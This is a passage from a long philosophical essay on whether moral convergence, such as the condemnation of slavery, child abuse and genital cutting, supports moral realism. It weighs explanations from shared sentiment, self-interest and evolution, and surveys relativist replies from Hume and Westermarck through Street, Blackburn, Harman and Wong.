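4. People tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust.
5. So people were likely to abolish slavery.

An anti-realist could replace "more accurate" with "more liberal" in the first line and "unjust" with "illiberal" in the second, and the abolition of slavery would be just as predictable. Moral truth adds to the explanation only if it explains why the reformers pushed in a liberal direction. Huemer answers that they grasped moral truths by the same kind of reasoning that gives people knowledge of mathematics. He doesn't explain how that reasoning works, but he points out that people know many mathematical truths even though those truths don't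 cause beliefs either.

Huemer's version doesn't combine easily with the static one. He expects early societies to disagree about morality, just as they disagreed about the origin of the earth, and to converge only after centuries of correction. A rule that all peoples have always accepted doesn't fit this pattern. He could say that some moral truths are obvious from the start, like simple sums, but shared sentiment would also lead us to expect ancient and effortless agreement that harming children is wrong.

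### Independent discoveries or one connected change?

Hopster argues that the changes were connected, which makes Huemer's coincidence less remarkable. Campaigns against slavery encouraged campaigns against racism, and the break-up of empires went together with the idea that peoples should govern themselves. In the United States, the movements for racial and sexual equality didn't always support each other, but both appealed to rights and each influenced the other.

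Societies also influenced one another by example, negotiation and force. The American Revolution set a precedent for the French one, and India's independence movement inspired others. Governments negotiated the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights together at the United Nations, rather than each arriving at it separately.

Finally, many societies became richer, healthier, better educated and more dependent on trade during the same period, and Hopster thinks that these changes made liberal values easier to adopt. He cites the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who found that people had recognised moral objections to slavery long before abolition succeeded. The abolitionists lacked a workable alternative until wage labour in a market economy provided one. *The dynamics of moral progress* similarly argues that changes in social, economic and epistemic conditions are the main cause of moral progress,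 though changes in belief and in institutions are closely connected.

Hopster concedes that mutual influence explains why the changes went together but not why they went in a liberal direction. He attributes the direction to the problems that modern societies had to solve, such as how people of different ethnicities could deal with one another regularly, and to the lessons people drew from two world wars and Nazi rule. This part of his account is less convincing, because global trade created such dealings centuries before liberal values spread, and traders bought and sold slaves for much of that time.

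He also thinks that trying to be consistent can change people's moral views. Someone who condemns dog-fighting but buys factory-farmed meat may be unable to say what the difference is, and so change her mind about the meat. Similarly, people who have won rights for themselves may struggle to explain why others shouldn't have them. Hopster admits that consistency doesn't always make people more liberal, so something else must determine the direction in which their views change.

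A realist can accept most of this history. Slaveholders and their customers had a strong interest in believing that slavery was acceptable, and wage labour weakened that interest, so perhaps people could then see the injustice more clearly. Hopster would reply that historians can explain abolition without assuming that people saw the injustice more clearly. He concludes that history favours anti-realism. Hanno Sauer goes further in *Moral Teleology* and argues that realism cannot account for moral progress at all. Hopster's evidence supports a more modest conclusion, that the spread of liberal values gives realism little support, because what causes a belief may not show whether it is true.

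### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Hassan accepts for the sake of argument that moral agreement has grown, and asks whether people changed their minds because of good arguments. Moral debate can also produce agreement because some speakers are eloquent or good-looking, or because some listeners don't want to stand out. In a well-known experiment from the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a stationary spot of light in a dark room and asked how far it moved. Their estimates differed at first but converged once they gave them in front of one another.

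People can also converge without any debate. More and more people buy the same brands of phone and trainers, but nobody infers from this that there are objective truths about which brand to buy. A group may care more about having a common rule than about which rule it has, as when a football team chooses a shirt colour. Rulers can reward people who adopt their values and penalise those who don't. Hassan gives the example of non-Muslims in early Islamic states, who had to pay a special tax and so had a financial reason to adopt their rulers' outlook. Their descendants could then grow up holding it sincerely.

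The same pressures exist in science, but Hassan thinks they matter less there because scientists broadly agree on how to settle a dispute. Two biologists who disagree can usually name an experiment that would decide between them, while people who disagree about a moral question often can't name a comparable test.

Hassan also considers explanations of the overall trend, including Nietzsche's view that equality and compassion became popular because they protected the weak from the strong. He doesn't defend this explanation, but says that the mere possibility of such explanations is enough to undermine the realist's argument. That is too strong, because an inference to the best explanation can be reasonable even if other explanations are possible. But some of the causes Hassan suggests certainly contributed to the trend, and he is right that realists need historical evidence that argument contributed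 more than money, force and conformity.

### Self-interest

Nathan Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, offers a single explanation of the trend towards liberalism. Most people dislike being bullied, exploited or killed, and resist when they can. Anthropologists have found no nomadic foragers who let one man give orders to another. Cofnas infers that early hunter-gatherers banded together against would-be tyrants and set up fairly equal societies, at least for men. Farming later made large hierarchies possible, and their armies destroyed or absorbed the foragers. In his view, the modern spread of liberalism is partly a return to what most people had wanted all along.

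One group's success encourages others. In 1780 an enslaved woman named Bett heard the new Massachusetts constitution read aloud, including its declaration that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why, if the American revolutionaries had recognised a moral truth about equality, they didn't apply it to their slaves from the start. He thinks it more likely that the revolutionaries and the slaves each pursued their own interests. He adds that as societies become safer and richer, people become less used to violence and more sympathetic to others, which makes them more liberal still.

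Cofnas argues that realism and anti-realism can both predict convergence, so convergence alone favours neither. He doesn't claim to have refuted realism.

Self-interest doesn't explain concern for children well, because children can't form a coalition, start a revolution or sue. Adults who were cut or abused as children have some bargaining power, and survivors in Ireland, Australia and The Gambia have used it, but most of them were too old to benefit from the protections they demanded for children. Cofnas therefore has to use sympathy to explain much of the change in how children are treated. He argues that sympathy evolved because it helped our ancestors to reproduce, so he doesn't regard it as a guide to moral truth.

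Marcus Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts Cofnas's history but denies that it discredits every kind of moral realism. He agrees that it defeats Huemer's argument for what he calls robust realism, the view that moral truths are irreducible and independent of what anyone wants. But some philosophers, from Thomas Hobbes onwards, have held that moral truths concern what it is rational for people to do, given their own aims. If they are right, people who work out that oppression is against their long-term interests are discovering moral truths, and the self-interest in Cofnas's history leads people towards the truth.

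Theories of this kind also make predictions that historians could check. Arvan discusses David Gauthier, who argued that rational people will accept fair terms of cooperation because they can't expect others to accept anything less. Arvan's own theory appeals to people's uncertainty about their futures. If societies became liberal by one of these routes, that would be some evidence for the corresponding theory, but showing that morality consists in rational self-interest would need a separate argument.

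Arvan's position makes moral truth depend on what people want, so it is not moral realism in the sense that matters for this debate. It also has difficulty accounting for abusers who face no consequences. Arvan concedes that tyrants and slaveholders may have benefited from oppression all their lives, and that this raises the question of whether moral norms apply to everyone. A Brother whose order quietly moved him from school to school, and who felt no sympathy for the boys, may have had little self-interested reason to stop. Most critics of relativism want to say that what he did was wrong regardless of his interests.

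### Treaties against cutting and child abuse

Governments reached their agreements on genital cutting and child abuse by negotiating with one another. Poland proposed a convention on children's rights in 1978, and governments negotiated the text for about ten years before the General Assembly adopted it. The 196 parties accepted the same document, so their acceptances are not 196 independent pieces of evidence. Governments also negotiated the General Assembly's 2012 consensus against genital cutting as a single agreement.

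Governments also had reasons to join that had little to do with morality. In 1996 the United States Congress told American representatives at the World Bank and similar bodies to oppose loans to countries where cutting was customary, unless their governments were taking steps to educate people against it. Since 2008 two UN agencies have run and funded a joint programme against the practice. A minister in a poor country could support a ban because she thought cutting was wrong, because she wanted the loan, or both, and her vote would be the same in each case. In terms of the worked example, these incentives raise the chance of official agreement even if moral rules are cultural inventions, so the agreement is weaker evidence against that explanation.

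An agreement reached through joint negotiation still has some value as evidence. Doctors around the world learned from the same textbooks that germs cause disease, but they could test it on their own patients. Agreement on a belief learned from others keeps much of its value as evidence if people examine the belief for themselves and are free to reject it. Some villages that gave up cutting had discussed it at length, and some governments attached conditions to the children's convention, so not everyone was repeating what donors wanted to hear. But money and pressure make it hard to tell how much of the agreement came from people's own judgement.

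People condemned child sexual abuse before the 1989 treaty. Irish religious orders were already hiding abuse in the 1940s because they expected the public to be appalled. This older agreement is better evidence than the treaty against the view that moral codes are invented without constraint, although it probably owed a good deal to a shared Christian tradition. It is also the kind of agreement that shared sentiment would explain most easily.

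### Realism without convergence

Huemer says that anti-realists can't count disagreement as evidence against realism while refusing to count agreement as evidence for it. Hassan denies this symmetry, but Huemer is right as a matter of probability theory. If finding disagreement would make realism less likely, finding none must make it more likely. The increase may be tiny, however, and the hypothesis that agreement comes from shared sentiment may gain just as much support.

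The American philosopher Sarah McGrath avoids the dispute by denying that realism predicts agreement. She argued in 2010 that there is no reason to believe that rational and informed people would agree about objective moral truths if there are any, although many realists and anti-realists have assumed this. She also argued that realists are committed only to trivial claims about convergence. One such claim would be that people who know all the moral truths agree about them.

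A man could reason perfectly and know every medical fact, yet think that the pain of other people's children doesn't matter. He couldn't be corrected by logical argument or medical evidence. A realist can say that he is mistaken and may never find out. People have no way of discovering many truths, such as what Julius Caesar ate for breakfast on his last day.

This protects realism from the argument that moral disagreement refutes it, but it greatly weakens the convergence argument. If realism alone gives no reason to expect agreement, the 90 per cent in the worked example was too high. Lowering it to 50 per cent would leave moral perception with a probability of 38 per cent and shared sentiment with 61 per cent. Realists can justify a higher figure by explaining how people come to know moral truths, as Huemer does, but they then have to explain why so many people still disagree. Without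 such an account, they risk leaving moral truths inaccessible. The realist Russ Shafer-Landau, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, says that kind of realism would be coherent but have "about zero appeal".

A realist who follows McGrath can say that Ahmadu is rational, well informed and wrong about genital cutting. But unless the realist can explain why most people's moral judgement is reliable, they can't cite the number of people who condemn the practice as evidence that Ahmadu is the one who is wrong.

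## The objection that agreement reflects shared human sentiment

Anti-realists can explain why people agree in condemning cruelty to children without supposing that anyone has perceived a moral truth. Human beings have similar feelings about children, so they arrive at similar rules. In the same way, people everywhere find rotten meat disgusting, which protects human stomachs, but a vulture that eats the meat isn't making a mistake. In the worked example with three hypotheses, the explanation from shared feelings came out almost as probable as moral perception, though its defenders think it should be much more probable than that.

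### Hume's Athenians

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that morality depends on "some sentiment common to all mankind". In his view, a man who calls someone his enemy speaks only for himself, but if he calls that person vicious, he speaks from a point of view others can share and expects them to feel as he does. Hume thought they usually would, because people have enough sympathy with one another to prefer what helps human beings to what harms them, at least when their own interests aren't at stake.

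In *A Dialogue*, published with the *Enquiry*, Hume tested this theory on customs that shocked his readers. A traveller named Palamedes describes a distant nation whose most admired citizen has married his sister, killed his own child because he was short of money, and helped to murder a friend who had once saved his life. The narrator protests that such manners are scarcely compatible with human nature. Palamedes then reveals that he has been describing the ancients, chiefly the Athenians, under invented names, and that the murdered friend is Julius Caesar. Palamedes concludes that fashion, custom and law are the main foundation of moral judgement.

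The narrator answers that people reason from the same principles of praise and blame but reach opposite conclusions in different conditions. Similarly, the Rhine and the Rhone rise in the same mountains and gravity moves both, but one flows north and the other south because the ground slopes differently. An Athenian father who exposed his baby would say that he loved it, and that the poverty it would inherit from him was a greater evil than a death it could neither dread nor feel.

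Hume gives a similar account of the Greek custom of love affairs between men and youths, many of which modern law would class as abuse. He calls the custom blameable and traces it to the frequency of gymnastic exercises. He says the Greeks recommended it, "though absurdly", as a source of friendship and fidelity, which people value in every age. This explains why the Greeks valued the custom, but Hume doesn't consider how it harmed the youths.

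Hume also applies the method to the French. His narrator imagines telling the Athenians about a nation where parents shut several of their children up in jails, by which he means convents, so that another child, no more deserving, can enjoy the whole fortune. The example resembles the case of the rich Roman parents who exposed their younger children for the sake of the older ones' inheritance, and suggests that Hume's readers tolerated something similar.

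Hume claims that people have only ever praised a quality as a virtue because it was useful or agreeable, to its possessor or to others. In his view, societies differ in what they praise because they disagree about what is useful, because a quality such as courage is more useful in wartime, or because custom has made them care more about one kind of benefit than another. He is not a relativist about these judgments, because he thinks that "sounder reasoning and a larger experience" can correct mistaken conclusions. An Athenian father, for example, could have been wrong to think that poverty was worse than death.

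However, the theory is very flexible. If a father's love can explain both why he keeps a child and why he abandons it, the shared sentiment predicts little by itself, and his circumstances and beliefs provide most of the explanation. Hume also allows a large exception. Palamedes points out that people have admired both Diogenes, a Greek philosopher who mocked religion and indulged himself in public, and Pascal, a French religious writer who denied himself innocent pleasures in private. The narrator replies that an experiment that succeeds in air will not always succeed in a vacuum, and that people under the influence of religious superstition or philosophical enthusiasm no longer respond as human beings naturally do. Gambian supporters of genital cutting most often cite religious obligation, so Hume's exception covers one of the cases that most need explaining.

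### Westermarck on indignation

The Finnish philosopher and anthropologist Edward Westermarck developed the idea into a theory of how moral rules arise in *The Origin and Development of the Moral Ideas* (1906–08), and restated the theory in *Ethical Relativity* (1932). According to *Westermarck's Ethical Relativism*, W. T. Stace credited him with coining the phrase "ethical relativity".

Westermarck started from resentment, the hostility a creature feels towards whatever has hurt it. People can also feel resentment on behalf of others, beginning with their own children and companions. This resentment becomes moral indignation when it is impartial, meaning that the person would feel the same whoever the victim was. People who live together and have similar emotions grow indignant at the same things, and their customs come to express that indignation. Since people everywhere resent it when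 someone kills, injures or robs those they care about, Westermarck could explain why societies everywhere have rules against these acts without assuming that the acts are objectively wrong.

The British philosopher W. R. Sorley objected that moral judgements are about the act, not the feelings of the person judging it. Westermarck replied, in a passage that Lander University reproduces, that claiming objective validity for a judgement doesn't make it objectively valid, and that the claimed objectivity "may be a sheer illusion". This is a fair reply, but it shows only that an illusion is possible. Westermarck had to rely on his account of the emotions to show that it is likely.

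Lander University's study notes on his work explain that he did not think moral feelings were arbitrary. Nobody can simply decide to approve of tormenting a child. Critics of relativism sometimes treat this sense of compulsion as a sign that the wrongness is objective, but a deep and common emotion would feel just as inescapable.

Westermarck was less confident than Hume that better reasoning would lead people to agree about morality. He attributed many moral differences to ignorance and circumstances, but thought that some come from differences in how far people's sympathy extends. A Roman who abhorred the abuse of freeborn children but ignored the abuse of slaves may have been right about the facts and simply not cared about slaves. Shared emotion can therefore produce the same rule in every society even if societies disagree about whom it protects.

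### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Hume couldn't say why human beings have these sentiments. Westermarck looked to Darwin for the answer, and the American philosopher Sharon Street has turned the Darwinian answer into an argument against realism. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that felt drawn to protect its young would leave more descendants than one that took kinship as a reason to do harm and attacked them.

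Street supposes that selection acted on simple tendencies, not that genes carry the belief that parents ought to look after their children. A bird may feel a pull towards feeding its chicks, for example, and a chimpanzee may sense that a threat to its offspring calls for a response. Such tendencies later influenced the beliefs that people put into words. If people had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt that the situation demanded killing another male's offspring, and the mothers might not have held it against them.

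She then asks realists whether these evolutionary pressures had any connection with the independent moral truths they believe in. If they say there was none, forming moral beliefs would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A boat might arrive by luck, but most wouldn't, so most of our moral beliefs would probably be false. Street argues that careful reflection can't correct these beliefs, because people can test moral judgements only against other moral judgements, which have the same suspect origin.

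Suppose realists answer instead that our ancestors survived because they could grasp moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and compares it with a simpler one, the adaptive link account. On the simpler account, the judgement that one must protect a child was useful because it made parents protect their children, much as a reflex is useful because it pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Whether the judgement was true made no difference. Street gives three reasons for preferring this account:

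- It does without independent moral truths, so it assumes less.
- It is clearer about why the judgements helped. A creature that doesn't notice a fire may burn to death, but it is hard to see how failing to notice an irreducible moral truth would kill anyone.
- It explains more. People tend to favour their own group over outsiders, as selection would lead us to expect. Many of us now think that this tendency is mistaken, so a realist can hardly explain it as the perception of a truth.

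If Street is right, parents would condemn harm to their children whether or not such harm were objectively wrong. She thinks it far-fetched to conclude that cruelty might be acceptable or that nobody knows it is wrong, and she argues that realism leads to such scepticism. If moral truths instead depend in some way on what people value, it is no coincidence that beliefs shaped by selection are often true, because selection also shaped the values that make them true.

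Street admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative and presents the argument as conditional on them. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, adds that even if a belief is adaptive, people may hold it for some other reason. That caution matters for many of the moral beliefs that evolutionary theorists discuss, but least for care of offspring, since many other animals protect their young without moral teaching.

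### Sauer's argument from agreement

Street argues that realists can't explain why our moral beliefs are reliable. Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, makes the agreement itself into evidence against realism. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Truths that are independent of human beings are usually hard to discover. Finding them takes painstaking inquiry and careful method, often by professionals.
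2. Where truths are hard to discover, many people will get them wrong and disagree.
3. So if moral truths were independent of us, we would expect a great deal of moral disagreement.
4. In fact people agree about the fundamentals of morality.
5. So moral truths are probably not independent of us.

The sciences illustrate the first two steps. Most people find inertia and natural selection strange until they study them, and untrained intuitions about physics are often wrong. But no one needs formal teaching to learn that tormenting a child is wrong. Sauer suggests that a belief that comes so easily to everyone is more likely to originate in us than in a realm of facts that we have all managed to investigate successfully.

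Many truths that don't depend on human sentiment are easy to discover. Everyone knows that stones are hard and that babies need food. A realist can say that the wrongness of cruelty is similarly obvious, while the morality of taxation is harder to work out. The realist still has to explain how people detect obvious moral truths, since they can't touch wrongness as they can a stone. But the fact that a belief is easy to reach doesn't show that its truth depends on sentiment.

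Singh (2020), in *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*, applies Sauer's reasoning in reverse, to moral philosophers, who still disagree after centuries of painstaking inquiry. When David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 1,972 professional philosophers about their views, 26 per cent of the answers on ethical theory favoured deontology, which makes duties central, 24 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, 18 per cent favoured virtue ethics, and the rest favoured something else. If we should expect disagreement where truths are objective, these figures support realism. Other philosophers cite the same disagreement as evidence against realism, but Singh concludes that it is evidence for neither side.

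That conclusion is too quick, because ordinary people can agree that one shouldn't torment children while philosophers disagree about why. Sauer's evidence and Singh's evidence bear on different questions. But Singh's objection, like Huemer's point about symmetry, implies that an anti-realist who uses Sauer's argument about cruelty to children can't also hold that disagreement about cruelty would have counted against realism.

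A more basic objection is that realism by itself predicts neither agreement, as McGrath points out, nor disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim that moral facts exist implies nothing about what people will believe without a further assumption about how accessible those facts are. We should expect agreement if they are easy to know, but disagreement for a long time if they are as hard to know as the facts of physics. Sauer assumes they would be hard to know, so his argument counts only against realists who share that assumption.

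The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates two claims. One is that the best explanation of people's moral views implies that there are no moral facts. The other is that it doesn't imply that there are any. The encyclopedia applies this distinction to Mackie's view that ways of life explain moral differences, but it applies equally well to explanations based on shared sentiment. Hume's sympathy and Westermarck's indignation could exist whether or not cruelty is objectively wrong. So explaining agreement by sentiment doesn't refute realism, though it removes some of the evidence for it.

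### Whether the argument proves too much

Shafer-Landau gives the example of someone who says there are exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish in the oceans, but took the number from the American trade deficit. The origin of his belief discredits it, even though nobody knows the true number. Street wants to discredit moral beliefs, as realists understand them, in the same way.

The philosopher Katia Vavova asks what principle lies behind such dismissals. Street compares evolution to a hypnotist who makes someone believe that Rutherford Hayes, the nineteenth American president, was the twentieth. The victim has no good reason to think that hypnosis leads to true beliefs about history, and so should give the belief up. This suggests the principle that nobody can rationally keep a belief without a good reason to think it true. The debunker has to add that a good reason must not assume any of the beliefs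 in question, because otherwise someone could reply that cruelty is obviously wrong.

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova objects that this principle would leave us with almost no knowledge. We can check our eyes against our hands and ears, but if someone questions all the senses at once, we have nothing left to check them with. We would also have to give up our scientific beliefs, including the belief in evolution that the argument started from. The moral realist would then be no worse off than anyone else.

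A debunker could rely instead on a weaker principle, that people should give up a belief when they have good reason to think it mistaken. But finding such a reason requires some idea of what the truth is like. We know that trade deficits have nothing to do with fish because we know a fair amount about both. If we set aside all our moral beliefs, we can't tell whether what is adaptive has anything to do with what is right. Vavova's later paper, *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, argues that this leaves the debunker with a dilemma. Either evolution gives us no reason to worry about our moral beliefs, or it does and we can correct them.

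Vavova's argument is a good defence of people who believe without independent proof that cruelty is wrong. It helps the convergence argument much less, because someone who offers agreement as evidence of moral truth has to show that moral truth helps to explain the agreement. Street can also point to a difference between morality and perception. The best explanation of why several people see a table includes the table, whereas her explanation of why people condemn cruelty doesn't include its objective wrongness.

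### If evolution favoured what is good

Some realists accept Street's account of evolution but deny that it makes true moral beliefs a matter of luck. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, argues that a realist's hardest task is to explain why people's normative beliefs correlate with independent normative truths. Two clocks may agree because one controls the other or because somebody set them both. Realists can't say that moral beliefs determine moral truths, and Enoch doesn't say that moral truths cause moral beliefs. He looks for a third factor that links them, and philosophers call such replies *third-factor* accounts.

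*Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* describes their common method, which is to assume one substantive moral claim and use it to show that moral beliefs are mostly reliable. Enoch assumes that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. Selection favours beliefs that help creatures survive. If survival is good, these beliefs will tend to recommend things that are good, without anyone needing to perceive their goodness.

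In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune supposes that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad. Evolution made our ancestors enjoy food, company and the welfare of their children, and they came to value what they enjoyed. If pleasure is good, they were mostly right to value these things. If pleasure isn't good and pain isn't bad, most of our beliefs about value are false, but Skarsaune thinks everyone should accept this conditional claim, so it is not a problem for realists.

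Skarsaune's assumption makes it easy to explain why people are right that pain is bad for a child, but not yet why adults are right to condemn other adults for causing it. He distinguishes the claim that pain gives the sufferer a reason to avoid it from the claim that it gives everyone a reason to prevent it, and only the second comes close to a prohibition on cruelty.

Enoch's assumption that reproductive success is somewhat good implies that exposing infants can be somewhat good too. In a famine, parents may raise more surviving children if they abandon a newborn and feed the older ones, so selection could have favoured a willingness to do this. Enoch can answer that other considerations outweigh survival, but then the third factor alone can't show that people who condemn exposure are right.

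According to Vavova, Street's main objection is that third-factor replies are "trivially question-begging" because they assume the truth of beliefs whose reliability is in doubt. Vavova agrees that there is something suspicious about a realist who concedes that evolution was a bad guide and then insists that we were lucky. But if Street rules out every moral assumption, no realist could answer her, which again raises the worry that the standard is too strict.

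Even if a third-factor reply succeeds, critics of relativism who rely on it must give up the convergence argument. Skarsaune says that his explanation is not a tracking account. On his account, people would have come to think that pain was bad even if it had not been. His realism may be true, and his moral beliefs may be reasonable, but the number of societies that share them is no longer evidence that they describe an independent truth.

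### The moral lottery

Dogramaci argues in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (*Ergo*, 2021) that Street's appeal to creatures that might have evolved with other values depends on a hidden premise, that their moral judgements really contradict ours. Street asks us to imagine beings who judge that infanticide is laudable or that plants are more valuable than people. If many groups contradict one another and none has better evidence than the rest, at most one of them can be right, and it is unlikely to be ours. With a hundred such groups, our chance is at most 1 in 100. But if the word that we translate as "laudable" means something different to these beings, they do not contradict us when they apply it to infanticide.

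Whether creatures who praise infanticide share our moral concepts depends on what gives thoughts their content, which philosophers dispute. Dogramaci considers the view that, within certain limits, the right interpretation of people is the one that makes as many of their beliefs true as possible. A translator who hears people apply a word to snow, milk and salt will take it to mean "white" rather than decide that it means "black" and that they are wrong every time. By the same reasoning, creatures who apply a word of praise to infanticide throughout their history probably don't have our concept of the laudable. Human moral concepts would then fit most of the things people apply them to, and people's reliability about morality would not be luck.

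Street and the American philosopher Gilbert Harman use similar ideas about interpretation to argue for relativism. Dogramaci replies that absolutism still holds, because two communities with different concepts can each state truths that hold for everyone, just as "milk is white" and "milk is liquid" are both simply true.

This reply may answer the lottery argument, but it creates two serious problems for critics of relativism. Moral agreement requires shared concepts as much as moral disagreement does, so they would have to establish that two hundred societies mean the same thing before counting their judgments as agreement. They also could no longer say that a radically different society has a false belief about cruelty, although they could still say that it acts wrongly. The reply hardly applies to genital cutting, since Isatou Touray and the Gambians who tried to repeal the ban argue in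 the same terms before the same court. It also doesn't affect Street's comparison of explanations, because sentiment can be the simpler explanation of human agreement even if no other creature disagrees with us.

### Sentiment as a way of detecting value

Hume's followers and many of their opponents assume that if feelings explain a moral judgement, moral facts don't. John McDowell and David Wiggins rejected that assumption in the 1980s, using colour as their model. A tomato looks red only to creatures with certain kinds of eyes, but it really is red, and someone who sees it in bad light can be wrong about it. Perhaps people likewise become aware of how bad cruelty is by feeling horror at it. Someone who didn't feel that horror would be missing something, as a colour-blind person is.

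McDowell recognised that a thing is red if it tends to look red to normal observers, but isn't dangerous just because it tends to frighten people, since they may be afraid of harmless spiders. To be dangerous, it has to merit fear, and on this view cruelty merits horror. Wiggins added that people refine their responses and their understanding of a quality together. They learn what is funny by laughing at things and by discovering that some of those things weren't very funny. Any definition of the funny in terms of appropriate laughter is circular, but Wiggins thought the circularity was harmless.

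If sentiments detect value, widespread agreement could be evidence of it, just as agreement among people with good eyesight is evidence of an object's colour. But there is no equivalent of an eye test to show whose sentiments are accurate. The women Shweder describes, who find uncut genitals ugly, can say that Western readers' revulsion at cut ones is unmerited, and Western readers can say the same about the women's reaction. This problem seldom arises with cruelty to children, because so few people lack the usual reaction. The theory is therefore most useful to critics of relativism in cases where nearly everyone already agrees, which are the cases where they least need it. It also isn't moral realism as most critics understand it, because value still depends partly on human responses.

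### Condemning a practice everywhere

A sentiment-based view seems to imply that cruelty would have been fine if human beings had felt differently about it. Simon Blackburn's expressivism is designed to avoid this. He agrees that moral judgements express attitudes, but he distinguishes the source of a judgement from its subject. Someone who says that it is wrong to kick a dog is expressing disapproval, but if you ask her what makes it wrong, she will mention the dog's pain and not her own feelings, and Blackburn thinks she is right.

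Blackburn treats "cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" in the same way. The speaker imagines a world of people with lion-like sentiments, but she reacts to it with her own, so she disapproves of cruelty there too. The sentence sounds like realism, but it expresses a moral attitude that an expressivist can hold as firmly as anyone else. This is how he can say that genital cutting is not acceptable anywhere.

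He also used the point against the comparison with colour. Blue things would become red if human eyes changed so that they looked red to everybody, but mistreating animals would not become permissible if everyone came to think it was, and people would have got worse.

Critics complain that Blackburn adopts the realist's conclusions without justifying them. The two positions can be hard to tell apart. Dogramaci, for example, defends a minimal realism on which moral truths are absolute, independent of our minds and easy to know, and regards expressivism as consistent with it. But Blackburn explains moral agreement by the attitudes people share, whereas the convergence argument needs moral truth to be part of the explanation. Someone who accepts Blackburn's view can still condemn cruelty in every society, but cannot use agreement to prove that the condemnation is objectively correct.

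### Sentiment and the two cases

The shared-sentiment explanation fits revulsion at cruelty to children well. Bloom cited babies' responses to physical attacks, which suggest that the reaction comes before any moral teaching. Street's version also predicts the prohibition's limits, because selection for care of kin and allies would produce a rule that protects a community's own children and often leaves out slaves and enemies. A realist has to say that people everywhere perceived the wrongness of cruelty and that bias then hid part of it from them. This may be true, but it requires one more explanation than Street's account.

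The explanation is incomplete even here, because selection for looking after one's own children doesn't obviously make anyone care about the neighbours' children. It needs Westermarck's resentment on behalf of others, or something similar. People can also condemn the same act from different feelings. Irish parents seem to have condemned it out of concern for the child, and the heads of the religious orders out of horror at impurity, which is a human sentiment too.

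Genital cutting is harder to explain because the people who arrange it love their daughters. Mothers who refuse it love theirs too, so parental love can't explain why they choose differently. The difference must come from their beliefs about childbirth, God and marriage, just as the slope of the ground determines which way Hume's rivers flow. The Sudanese films give this reading some support, since they changed viewers' attitudes without giving them new feelings.

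Shared human sentiment may be necessary for outsiders to condemn genital cutting, but because it is constant, it can't explain why their condemnation grew when it did. A few outsiders objected early, such as the Scottish missionaries who campaigned against cutting in Kenya in the 1920s. But when a United Nations council asked the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958 to study ritual operations on girls, the WHO's assembly declined, saying that the operations arose from social and cultural conditions outside its competence. By 1979, a WHO seminar in Khartoum was recommending that governments end the practice. In those two decades, more information had become available, women's movements and African campaigners had gained influence, and ideas about the role of international bodies had changed.

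It is also unclear why evolution would lead people in Oslo to care about girls in Sudan. Shafer-Landau lists concern for distant peoples and compassion for vulnerable strangers among the moral beliefs that do not seem at all adaptive, and suggests that realists could use these to check other moral beliefs. He concedes that this concern and compassion may still be indirect products of evolution. People might extend sympathy that evolved for nearby children to any child whose suffering they hear described vividly enough, just as they feel protective towards kittens. That would fit Fessler and colleagues' finding that condemnation tends to weaken with distance.

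Sympathy for the girl still doesn't settle whether cutting is wrong, since Ahmadu and her opponents can both feel it. Hume would look for a difference of fact or circumstance behind their dispute. But if they agreed on every fact and still weighed belonging against bodily loss differently, their shared concern for girls would not show which of them was right.

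## How relativists accommodate universal prohibitions

Gilbert Harman and David Wong, two of relativism's best-known defenders, both leave room for universal prohibitions. A practice that everybody condemns seems harder for a relativist to explain than one that people disagree about. A relativist could say that Ahmadu and her opponents are each right about genital cutting by their own standards, but if everybody condemns a practice, there is no standard by which it is right.

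### Refuting relativism and constraining it

Metaethical relativism is compatible with complete moral agreement, as Kagan pointed out. In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, Harman compares morality to motion, which exists only relative to some background. A comet may be moving relative to the sun, the earth and every catalogued star, but it is at rest relative to a probe flying beside it, so it has no absolute motion. Similarly, "hurting a child for fun is wrong" could be true relative to every code anyone has ever lived by, but false relative to a code nobody has adopted.

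A critic might try to show the stronger claim that no moral code human beings could live by would permit the practice. This would constrain relativism by ruling out some codes, but several might remain, just as gravity and the strength of steel rule out many bridge designs but still leave more than one that works.

Such a prohibition would refute cultural relativism as Tilley defines it, but not Wong's relativism. Wong denies only that there is a single true morality, so he can accept a prohibition that all the true moralities share.

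Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, defends a version of relativism that requires only one moral difference between two people. Both must be subject to some moral demands, but at least one demand must apply to only one of them, and no deeper moral demand on both can explain this difference by their circumstances. Driving on the left in England and on the right in France fails this test, because both drivers are following the same deeper rule, to use the side that law and custom require. Harman thinks cruelty to animals passes it, and cites Brandt's account of the Hopi. If he is right about that case, his relativism is true even if many other demands apply to everyone.

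### Wong's limits

Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, recalls growing up Chinese American in the Midwest, where his European American friends seemed to have lighter family duties than he did. He contrasts moralities centred on relationships and community with those centred on personal autonomy and rights, and argues that neither kind is the only true one.

His theory begins with what he calls moral ambivalence. Someone feels it when she disagrees with another person about a serious moral question, sees that the other person is being reasonable, and becomes less confident that her own answer is uniquely right. Wong thinks this typically happens when two people hold the same values but rank them differently. Christopher Gowans, who reviewed Wong's 2006 book *Natural Moralities* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes an explanation that runs roughly as follows:

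1. Moralities have two functions, to sustain cooperation and to help individuals flourish.
2. Human nature limits how a morality can do this. People have physical and social needs, for example, and nearly everyone is partly selfish.
3. So some moralities are inadequate, whatever their followers think of them.
4. These limits are too loose to select a single morality. Several pass, and they differ mainly in how they rank values they share.
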